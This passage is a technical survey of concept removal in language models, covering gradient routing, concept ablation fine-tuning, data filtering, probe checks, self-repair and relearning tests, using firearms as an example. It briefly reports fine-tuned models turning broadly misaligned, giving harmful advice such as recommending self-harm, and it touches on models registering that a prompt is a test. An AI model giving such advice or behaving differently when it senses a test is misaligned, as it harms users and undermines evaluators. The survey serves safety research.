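Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared it with two filtered models. The first trained without the biology articles, and the second also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model did worse at biology than either. On the three related subjects, it did better than the second filtered model but worse than the first, so forgetting more biology also meant losing some related knowledge. It was also slightly worse on general knowledge, by about as much as an ordinary model would be if trained with 5% less computation.

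*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), extends the approach to several subjects at once. They add a small module for each subject to every MLP block, and route the subject's texts mainly to its own modules. Switching off a subject's modules approximates a model trained without those texts. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the results stayed close to those of models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They measured prediction error rather than the ability to answer questions.

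Routing has to begin before the model learns the concept. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied selective masking to a model that had already finished its main training. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the remaining model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because masking keeps new knowledge out of the original weights but doesn't remove what is already there. Routing can still separate what a finished model learns later. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) freezes the original weights and routes later training into small add-on modules, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

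### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model more than the developer intended. When researchers fine-tune a model to write code with security holes, for example, it may also start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as recommending self-harm. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) aims to let the model learn the task without the side effect. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, a post by the researchers who developed it, describes the steps:

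1. Fine-tune the model normally and find the main directions in which its activations changed. An SAE can supply candidate directions instead.
2. Read the texts on which each direction is strong, and select the directions that represent an unwanted concept. For insecure code, these included directions for crime, violence and secrets.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting out the selected directions throughout. This removes them from the activations and also blocks the gradients that would pass through them.
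4. Run the finished model without any projection.

The model has to learn the task without using the removed directions. On the insecure-code task, CAFT reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion, and both could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also reduced misalignment, but the CAFT models were much less misaligned at the same level of insecure code. Directions the researchers selected by reading worked better than random ones.

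It's less clear why CAFT works. A commenter on the post objected that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, so removing the component may push the model towards or away from misalignment, as steering would. The researchers then tested the two parts of the method separately. In one model, removing the directions from the activations while leaving the gradients alone worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other model, that didn't help, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The researchers had no firm explanation for the difference.

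CAFT also solves a narrower problem than the other methods, because the finished model keeps the concept. A developer could use it to stop a model from relying on gender when it learns to choose pronouns, but not to remove knowledge of firearms. CAFT depends on finding the right directions. It failed on a task that required separating subject-verb agreement from pronoun choice, where the researchers struggled to isolate features for each. Even with the right directions removed, the model may learn another unwanted solution.

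### Comparison with filtering the training data

An alternative is to remove texts about the concept before training, which takes little extra computation for a single model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter used less than 1% of the computation that training did, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. But if a developer wants several versions, such as one with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else, filtering needs a separate training run for each, whereas routing produces them all in one run. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with five versions, routing used a fifth of the computation that separate runs would have. CAFT needs only fine-tuning, but a person has to interpret and select the directions. How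 much computation it would take to anchor a concept in a language model is unknown.

Filtering depends heavily on labels, which can be wrong. A strict filter also removes harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering single words instead of whole documents removes less harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares the two methods for removing medical knowledge while keeping biology. When both left the model with the same level of medical knowledge, filtering words preserved more of its biology knowledge, though its scores on biology questions still fell slightly.

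A loose filter has the opposite problem, because the model learns from every text that the filter misses. Routing tolerates missed texts much better. Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled and tested the models on the subjects they had tried to remove. The filtered model predicted texts on those subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the routed model. In an experiment on removing Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled number. This tolerance would be most useful for a concept without clear boundaries, such as consciousness, where any labelling will miss a lot. But such a concept also has many closely related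 concepts, which the reserved weights could absorb.

Fine-tuning can restore a concept after either approach. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text after selective masking, 85 to 92 million after filtering and only 13 million after RMU, which edits a finished model. Adding other training steps to filtering can make a concept harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and interleaved steps that made it worse at medicine. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

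A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use it. The model may also work some of it out from related subjects. Cloud and colleagues argue that a model might learn enough from general biology to help build a biological weapon, even if it never saw a text about one. Routing could in principle confine a narrower ability than filtering can, but Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap substantially.

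A filtered model can also still distinguish the filtered category from other text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained linear probes on filtered models, and the probes distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model did. They were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The paper attributes this to the models separating familiar text from unfamiliar text, which requires no medical knowledge. If the aim is to remove knowledge, this ability is harmless and even useful, because a developer can still train the model to decline medical questions. But filtering could fail to remove the idea "this is a test", because the model might still register that test prompts are unlike anything it trained on.

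Word-level filtering is the natural first choice for a developer training a new model without knowledge of firearms, if a classifier can find most of the relevant text. Routing is the better choice if the labels miss much of that text, or if some users should have a version that keeps the knowledge. Both require a new training run, so anyone working with a finished model has to use projections, features or weight edits instead.

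## Checking that the concept is gone

After any of these edits, the researcher has to check whether the concept is still in the model. Most people first test whether a probe can detect it in the edited activations. Neither result is conclusive, so the researcher needs other checks too.

### Four measures of a concept subspace

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes four measures of how well a subspace isolates a concept. The method splits each activation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, then trains separate probes on each part. Some probes predict the target concept, and others predict a second concept that should survive the edit. In the table, "acc" is a probe's accuracy, "err" is its error rate, and a guess always picks the most common label.

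| Measure | Formula | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | acc(target, inside) | acc(target, whole activation) | acc(target, guess) |
| Leakage | acc(target, outside) | acc(target, guess) | acc(target, whole activation) |
| Purity | err(other, inside) | err(other, guess) | err(other, whole activation) |
| Interference | err(other, outside) | err(other, whole activation) | err(other, guess) |

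Projecting out the subspace keeps only the part of each activation that lies outside it, so leakage and interference describe what remains in the edited model, while retention and purity describe what the edit removed. All four depend on how well a probe works on the unedited activations. If the probe could barely detect firearms there, low leakage is weak evidence that the edit removed the concept.

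Naowarat and colleagues tried the measures on BERT's activations for short biographies, which had labels for two genders and 28 professions. They compared several ways of finding a subspace, including LEACE and logistic regression, which takes the subspace from a trained classifier's weights. The results, in percent, were:

| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
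| Gender | Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession | Best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

Logistic regression and LEACE each found a subspace that fully holds gender. But a new probe could still detect gender almost perfectly outside the logistic regression subspace, and only slightly better than guessing outside the LEACE subspace. So even when a subspace fully holds a concept, the activations may hold the same information elsewhere.

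For example, suppose two coordinates each carry a copy of the firearms label, which is 1 for gun texts and 0 for others, plus some noise. The noise in the second copy has ten times the variance, so a classifier gives the first copy ten times the weight, and its direction is (10, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves the line through (1, −10), along which the two groups' averages still differ by 0.90, so a new classifier can recover the label from the second copy. Projecting out the difference between the groups' averages, (1, 1), instead leaves the line through (1, −1), along which the averages are equal.

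The same caution applies to comparisons between concepts. If one method finds a firearms direction whose cosine similarity to the hunting direction is 0.6, another method may find a different direction that represents firearms just as fully but has a different cosine similarity to hunting.

Interference also depends on which concept the researcher removes. Removing gender with LEACE raised the error on profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing profession raised the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Gender takes up one dimension here and profession takes up many, so the profession subspace has more room to overlap with gender. Someone suppressing the concept of firearms should measure the effect on hunting directly, because testing the reverse edit could give a very different result.

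### Testing the edit on new data

LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit. A linear probe trained on the same data must therefore fail, and its failure doesn't show whether a probe would also fail on other texts. Naowarat and colleagues avoided this problem by using three separate sets of data, one to fit the subspace, one to train the probes and one to test them. This is why LEACE's gender leakage was 58.6% rather than 53.5%. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, it was 68.5%.

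The effect was much larger in HuBERT, a speech model. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to recordings of 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on 40 other speakers. The probes still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% before the edit and 2.7% for guessing. When they fitted LEACE to the probes' training data instead, the probes' accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

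Fitting a subspace of the same size to more speakers (1,172) reduced leakage only slightly, to 39.7%. Reducing it to 3.7% required removing 700 of the 768 dimensions, and by then the error in recognising speech sounds had risen from 12.2% to 36.6%.

Speakers are an open-ended category, since any sample leaves out almost all of them. Firearms are partly open-ended too, because there are thousands of gun models and new ones keep appearing. A researcher who fits an edit to texts about pistols and hunting rifles should test it on texts about firearms left out of the fitting, such as muskets and machine guns.

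### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe is trained on unedited activations and then applied to edited ones, while a retrained probe is trained on the edited activations. In the example with two copies of the label, projecting out (10, 1) makes the frozen probe give every text the same score, so the concept appears to be gone, but a retrained probe finds the second copy.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this gap for the language of a text. They took 7,500 maths problems in eleven languages and computed the average activation for each language. The differences between these averages span ten dimensions, which they projected out of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then trained probes to identify the language of 250 different problems, always testing each probe on problems it had not seen in any language.

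| Model | Frozen probe | Frozen probe, main directions removed without using labels | Frozen probe, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |
| R1-Distill | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

Retrained probes scored at least 99.7% in every test, including tests that removed up to 100 dimensions, while guessing scores about 9%. So the frozen probes failed on three models even though nearly all the information about language was still there.

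The label-free control shows that a frozen probe's failure is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Removing the ten main directions of variation, which the researchers found without any language labels, disrupted the frozen probes about as much as removing the language subspace did. A random control alone would not have revealed this, because random directions carry little of the activations' variation and removing them has little effect.

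The retrained probes probably succeeded for the same reason that LEACE leaked in HuBERT. The projection makes every language's average activation equal on the 7,500 problems used to fit it, so no linear probe should beat guessing on those problems. The 250 test problems came from another collection, where the languages' averages presumably also differ in directions the projection doesn't remove. At the layers where the subspace captured least, it captured only 24% to 45% of the squared length of the difference between the activations for two translations of the same test problem.

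Retrained probes also detect edits that weaken a concept without removing it. If an edit halves the component along a direction, a new probe can compensate by doubling its weight on that direction. The soft projection of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues has this weakness because it never shrinks the component along any direction to zero. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports that the balanced accuracy of new probes, averaged over three models and seven concepts, was 0.893 both before and after an edit of this kind.

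A frozen probe's failure to find the concept doesn't show that the model's later layers can't use it, because the probe's weights may differ from those of any later layer. The only way to find out is to run the edited model. There is still a reasonable argument for frozen probes if the evaluator only wants to change what the model does. The later layers also keep their old weights, so they might be unable to use information that only a retrained probe can find.

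Punglia and colleagues weakened the language subspace in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 and strengthened it in the late layers, on the idea that differences between languages interfere with reasoning in the middle layers. This is a milder edit than the full projection they tested with probes. Correct answers rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

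The model probably gained accuracy by switching to a language in which it does better. Punglia and colleagues got a similar gain without any edit by replacing the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones. Accuracy on problems in nine other languages rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. One of the 37 versions of the edit, which removed a single dimension, slightly raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language, to 64.2%. However, they used the same problems to select that version and to score it.

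### What a probe cannot show

A probe may succeed because it learned the labels itself during training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags, which a probe can do only by memorising words. A small neural network scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the neural network and 26 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's score on parts of speech is better evidence about ELMo.

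A firearms probe could memorise that "rifle" and "pistol" count as firearms. If it still works after the edit, the activations may still encode which word was used but no longer encode the concept of a gun. Testing the probe on gun words absent from its training data would help show whether the concept remains.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags make an unnatural task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best possible probe for the control simply memorises each word's tag. A more useful control targets the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier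 in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC averaged 0.28 higher than the control's in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

A probe can miss a concept that is still present because it is the wrong kind of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested erased activations with a neural network, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On one dataset, where guessing scored 50.1%, the three probes scored 52.9%, 56.0% and 57.3% respectively. Someone who had tried only the neural network would have concluded that almost nothing was left. Trying several kinds of probe and reporting the most accurate is safer, but it can't rule out a trace that none of them can detect.

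### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured how the model's predictions changed. They used INLP to remove six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from the activations that BERT's word-prediction layer receives. BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly, a high score because the words were visible in its input. Five of the six properties gave these results:

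| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. When BERT had to predict hidden words, though, removing phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, somewhat more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much BERT relied on a property, although six is a small number.

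The random control prevents a large overestimate of how much a model relied on a concept. Removing detailed part of speech took out 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions and lowered its score by 82 points. Removing 585 random dimensions lowered it by 38 points, so only the other 44 points are evidence that BERT relied on part of speech.

Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether INLP had accidentally removed other properties. They gave the removed label back to the model and retrained the word-prediction layer. For detailed part of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7%, so the missing label could account for almost all of the loss. For the grammatical relation between each word and the word it depends on, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so INLP had evidently removed other information as well.

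Later work suggests that INLP was a poor choice for this. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares it with LEACE and with projecting out differences of means. In two of three cases, removing random directions affected the model's performance on its main task more than INLP did. This never happened with the other two methods. Performance also recovered more with those methods when the researchers gave the label back.

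To test this for firearms, a researcher could remove the estimated subspace and ask the target questions, then repeat the test removing as many random directions as the subspace has dimensions. If accuracy falls by the same amount both times, the test gives no evidence that the model used the firearms subspace to answer the questions.

### Later layers that compensate

The model may have been using what the edit removed even if its answers barely change, because later layers can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer (replaced its normal output), another layer compensated.

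In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured how much later parts of a model compensate for the removal of a single attention head. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the later parts restored more than was lost, and the model predicted the next word better without the head.

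Some of the repair comes from the model's rescaling of the residual stream, not from later attention heads or neurons. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so when the model rescales it to its standard length, everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the correct word's score was 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of that. Removing the head lowers the score to 14.5, but if rescaling enlarges what remains by 2%, the score rises to 14.79, and the net loss is only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect.

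Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components don't react to the damage at all. On their account, some components always push against an earlier signal, and removing the signal removes the push. They tested this on four models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1), through the midpoint between a true and a false statement (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component supported the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

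E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Suppose a component has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5. It contributes −0.3 in the unedited model, which counts against the correct answer, and 0.2 at λ = 0. Both values lie on the same line, so the component has not changed how it behaves, even though it may appear to be compensating for the edit.

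The lines predicted results at intermediate steps that the researchers had left out of the fit. They would not have done so if a component had suddenly switched on. This is good evidence for the account on this task, but the account may not cover all self-repair, since Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In their tests, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the repair.

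The λ scale also shows why setting an activation to zero can be a strange edit. Suppose a neuron's value is 7 on gun texts and 5 on matched texts without guns. The neutral midpoint is 6, so λ = 1 at 7 and λ = −1 at 5. Zero corresponds to λ = −6, far beyond the values in either kind of text. LEACE avoids this by measuring the concept from the average activation instead of from zero.

A component can matter even if removing it barely changes the model's answers, because later layers may compensate for the loss (self-repair). Researchers should also train probes at the layers after the edit, in case those layers rebuild the concept.

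### Relearning tests

Probes can detect only what appears in the activations, and a model's weights may hold knowledge that doesn't appear there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do badly on models edited with RMU even though people can still extract the knowledge in other ways. Fine-tuning can bring such knowledge back, but if the fine-tuning text contains the erased facts, the model may just be learning them again. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this:

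1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Erase all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If fine-tuning on some of the facts brings back the rest, the weights must have kept them, because the fine-tuning can't have taught them. Deeb and Roger would call a fact fully removed only if the edited weights carried no information about it. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the edited weights should not be predictably different.

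The researchers tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, using settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on 628 facts from the model's original training and tested them on 157 others. The edited models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the unedited model after the same fine-tuning. Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning seemed easier to remove, so a test that teaches a model invented facts and then erases them may overstate how well a method works.

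The 88% may overstate recovery, because the calculation doesn't subtract correct guesses. On four-choice questions where the unedited model scores 75%, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as 33% recovery.

Much knowledge about firearms fails the independence condition, because a model that relearns how to load one rifle can probably work out how to load another. The test needs arbitrary facts, such as the year each rifle entered service.

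Another common test measures how quickly the knowledge returns. The speed is hard to interpret without a comparison, ideally to a model that never had the knowledge, such as the filtered models that Shilov and colleagues compared with RMU. But *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies systems that store facts as vectors, finds that even a model retrained without the erased facts seemed to regain some of them during fine-tuning.

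The choice of fine-tuning text also affects the result. *BLUR* (2025) reports that even text barely related to the erased subject restored some knowledge, and that more relevant text restored more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), however, sentences about the same people or things in a different format did not restore the erased answers, while sentences about others in the same format did. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned on related paragraphs, so EMBER's relearning scores might be worse with text that imitates the test questions. A careful test would try both kinds of text.

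*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore an erased concept. In a small model whose contents the researchers could read directly, this fine-tuning moved the weights in almost the opposite direction from the erasure.

### Restoration tests

A restoration test puts the concept's features back into the edited model's activations and checks whether the behaviour returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Suppression or Deletion* to distinguish deletion, where the concept is missing from every layer, from suppression, where middle layers still represent it but the output doesn't show it. Their definition of suppression is narrower than the one used here.

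Jang and colleagues used 12 unlearning methods to make image classifiers forget one class, such as birds, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to identify the features for that class. They then ran the same image through the original and edited models, and measured how much these features differed. In the edited model, they shifted the features by ten times that difference, in the direction of their original values. Accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% with several of the methods, but stayed at 0% with one that resets whole layers.

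The test supplies the information it is meant to detect. A control model retrained from an earlier checkpoint without the bird images also recovered, to between 96% and nearly 100%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the control's earlier training on a much larger set of images, which left it with useful features for birds. But the control would also be expected to recover if features amplified tenfold could produce the answer "bird" by themselves. A failed restoration is ambiguous too, because the reset layers may be unable to use the restored features even if earlier layers still compute them.

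*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes a useful control for tests that add an erased concept's features back into an image generator. The control adds the features of a wrong concept, such as a truck, scaled to the same size. If the erased concept is firearms, a researcher could add the gun features in one run and boat features of equal strength in another. If knowledge of guns returns only with the gun features, the model's later layers can still use the concept when it is supplied. To show that the edited model also still computes the concept, the researcher needs to probe the model's activations before adding any features.

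### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and stop when the concept turns up. An evaluator who only needs to weaken the idea "this is a test" can leave out the relearning and restoration tests. Those tests also make little sense for a projection that runs alongside the model, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A developer who plans to release edited weights needs all seven:

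1. Train new linear probes on edited activations, using texts and kinds of gun that played no part in fitting the edit. If they do no better than guessing, this rules out a linear trace that the original fit missed in those texts.
2. Train several kinds of nonlinear probe and report the most accurate. This rules out traces that those kinds of probe can find. For any probe that succeeds, a control task rules out memorised words or another suspected shortcut as the explanation.
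3. Run the edited model and train probes at every later layer. This rules out the possibility that later layers rebuild the concept in a form those probes can detect.
4. Ask the held-out target questions, both open and multiple-choice. If the model does no better than guessing, this rules out ordinary use of the concept on questions of those kinds.
5. Repeat the edit with random directions, and with the main directions of variation found without labels. If these do much less harm to the target answers, this rules out general damage as the main cause of the loss.
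6. Fine-tune on some erased facts and test on independent ones, with a model that never knew them as a reference. If the edited model recovers no more than the reference does, this rules out hidden knowledge that fine-tuning of that kind and length can reach.
7. Put the original features back, and compare the result with a wrong concept of equal strength. If neither restores the answers, this rules out later layers that can still use those features in their original form.

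## Measuring what else changed

An edit can pass all of these checks and still damage other knowledge or change how the model behaves. The usual evidence against this is that the edited model scores about as well as before on a general benchmark such as MMLU. An unchanged score rules out widespread damage but is weak evidence of precision, because very few of the questions concern anything close to the target concept.

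Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions are about topics closely related to firearms, such as military history, and the edit lowers accuracy on them from 70% to 30%. The overall score falls by only 0.8 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

### Near neighbours and unscored behaviours

Unlearning tends to do the most damage close to the target. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), a model's answers on material it was supposed to keep changed more when that material's activations were closer to those of the erased material. *AUVIC* (2025) made an image-and-text model forget Donald Trump using gradient ascent, a crude method that trains the model to do worse on the target. Recall for two similar men, Biden and Johnson, fell to 11% and 23%, while recall for Taylor Swift stayed high.

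*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared how strongly 12 unlearning methods affected hazardous material, adjacent material and generic text in Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the methods affected the adjacent material at least as much as the hazardous material they targeted, but left generic text relatively unchanged, so all four would look precise on a general benchmark.

The same method can also have different effects in different models. RMU did almost nothing to Qwen3-32B, and its effects were partly confined to the target in the Llama models, but in Zephyr-7B it affected adjacent material at least as much as the target. *RippleBench* (2025) found that ELM was more consistent, with nearly the same pattern of effects in four model families. Since the evidence is mixed, it is safer to test each edit on the model in which it will be used.

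*RippleBench* also gives a reason to doubt good results on near neighbours. It groups questions by how far they are in meaning from the erased ones. After researchers erased hazardous biology, models failed the exact questions in the standard test but did much better on questions one step away. An edit like this would spare archery and fireworks only because it suppressed particular questions instead of the concept. Good scores on near neighbours are therefore evidence of precision only if the model also fails new questions about the target.

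Edits can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with knowledge. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three small models for several purposes, including making up fewer facts and giving less biased answers, then tested them on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points. Scores for social behaviours, such as flattery, and for moral and political judgements moved by over 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 in the other two models.

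Steering against made-up facts pushed Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across models, the shifts ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right. Few people would think to check political answers after such an edit, and someone who had checked only Gemma would have expected Llama to shift left too.

### A matrix of side effects

To search for unexpected changes more systematically, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered one behaviour at a time and measured 67 behaviours each time. These ranged from using analogies and asking clarifying questions to adding security checks to code. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ong and colleagues estimated each effect as follows:

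1. Take the difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts as the steering direction. Keep it only if steering along it reliably changes the intended behaviour. This left 52, 52 and 47 directions in the three models.
2. Find the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, at which the text stays coherent, and choose five evenly spaced strengths within it.
3. Run 96 prompts four times at each strength, which gives 20 answers per prompt. The prompts include vague requests, broken code and angry complaints, so that many behaviours have a chance to appear.
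4. Have a separate language model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. Average the 96 slopes and multiply by the width of the range, which gives the total change in score.

To test whether an effect was real, they divided the average slope by its standard error. They used the 96 slopes as observations rather than the 1,920 individual answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. They then corrected for the thousands of tests they ran.

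Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the smallest effect the design could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so the effects probably come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general. However, the random control covered only six entries in the matrix and used a single random seed.

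The scores are also only as reliable as the model that gave them. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores, the two sets of ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four.

About 64% of the variance in the matrix came from one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. For example, steering a model to take more initiative also made it give more examples. In ordinary text, the largest shared pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance in scores. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. A researcher should still check whether an edited model has become wordier or terser, because that is the most likely change. But this check would miss many significant effects, since about half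 of them came mostly from something other than the trade-off.

The side effects between two behaviours often depend on which one the researcher steers. In 18% to 26% of pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

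Steering towards behaviour A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. The cosine between the two steering directions can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever direction comes first. Suppose steering towards A adds (1, 0) to the activation, steering towards B adds (0, 1), and later layers detect A with the probe vector (1, −0.5) and B with (0.5, 1). Steering towards A raises the reading for B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers the reading for A by 0.5. The cosine between the steering directions is 0, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that neither affects the other.

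Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects that Ong and colleagues held out. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, and which version was best depended on the model.

The 33% to 50% figure does not estimate how much damage erasing a concept would do, because steering disturbs unrelated text more than projection does, and because the matrix measures the model's answers rather than the information stored in it.

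The same design works for erasure, though. *AUVIC* erased each of eight concepts in turn and tested the model on all eight. *PreUnlearn* (2026) keeps the model and the unlearning method fixed, erases one subject at a time, and tests every edited model on all the subjects. It also scores the erased texts separately from unseen passages that are close to them in meaning. A researcher could run the same test with firearms, archery, fireworks and hunting. If erasing any of the four damages the other three about equally, the damage probably comes from the method rather than from something special about firearms.

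### Forecasting side effects

Building the full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, so Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without any steering. They used between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model to train two things. One was a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, at a layer after the steered one. The other was a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer. If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, the predicted effect on behaviour j is

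(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Multiplying the added vector by W estimates what it becomes by the later layer, and the probe then measures how much that changes the reading for behaviour j. Unlike a cosine, this measure can differ between A's effect on B and B's effect on A.

Among the tenth of effects with the largest predicted size, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50% to 58%. Raw cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75%, which was not significantly different from the forecast statistically. The forecast was clearly better than raw cosine at ranking effects from most negative to most positive. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine.

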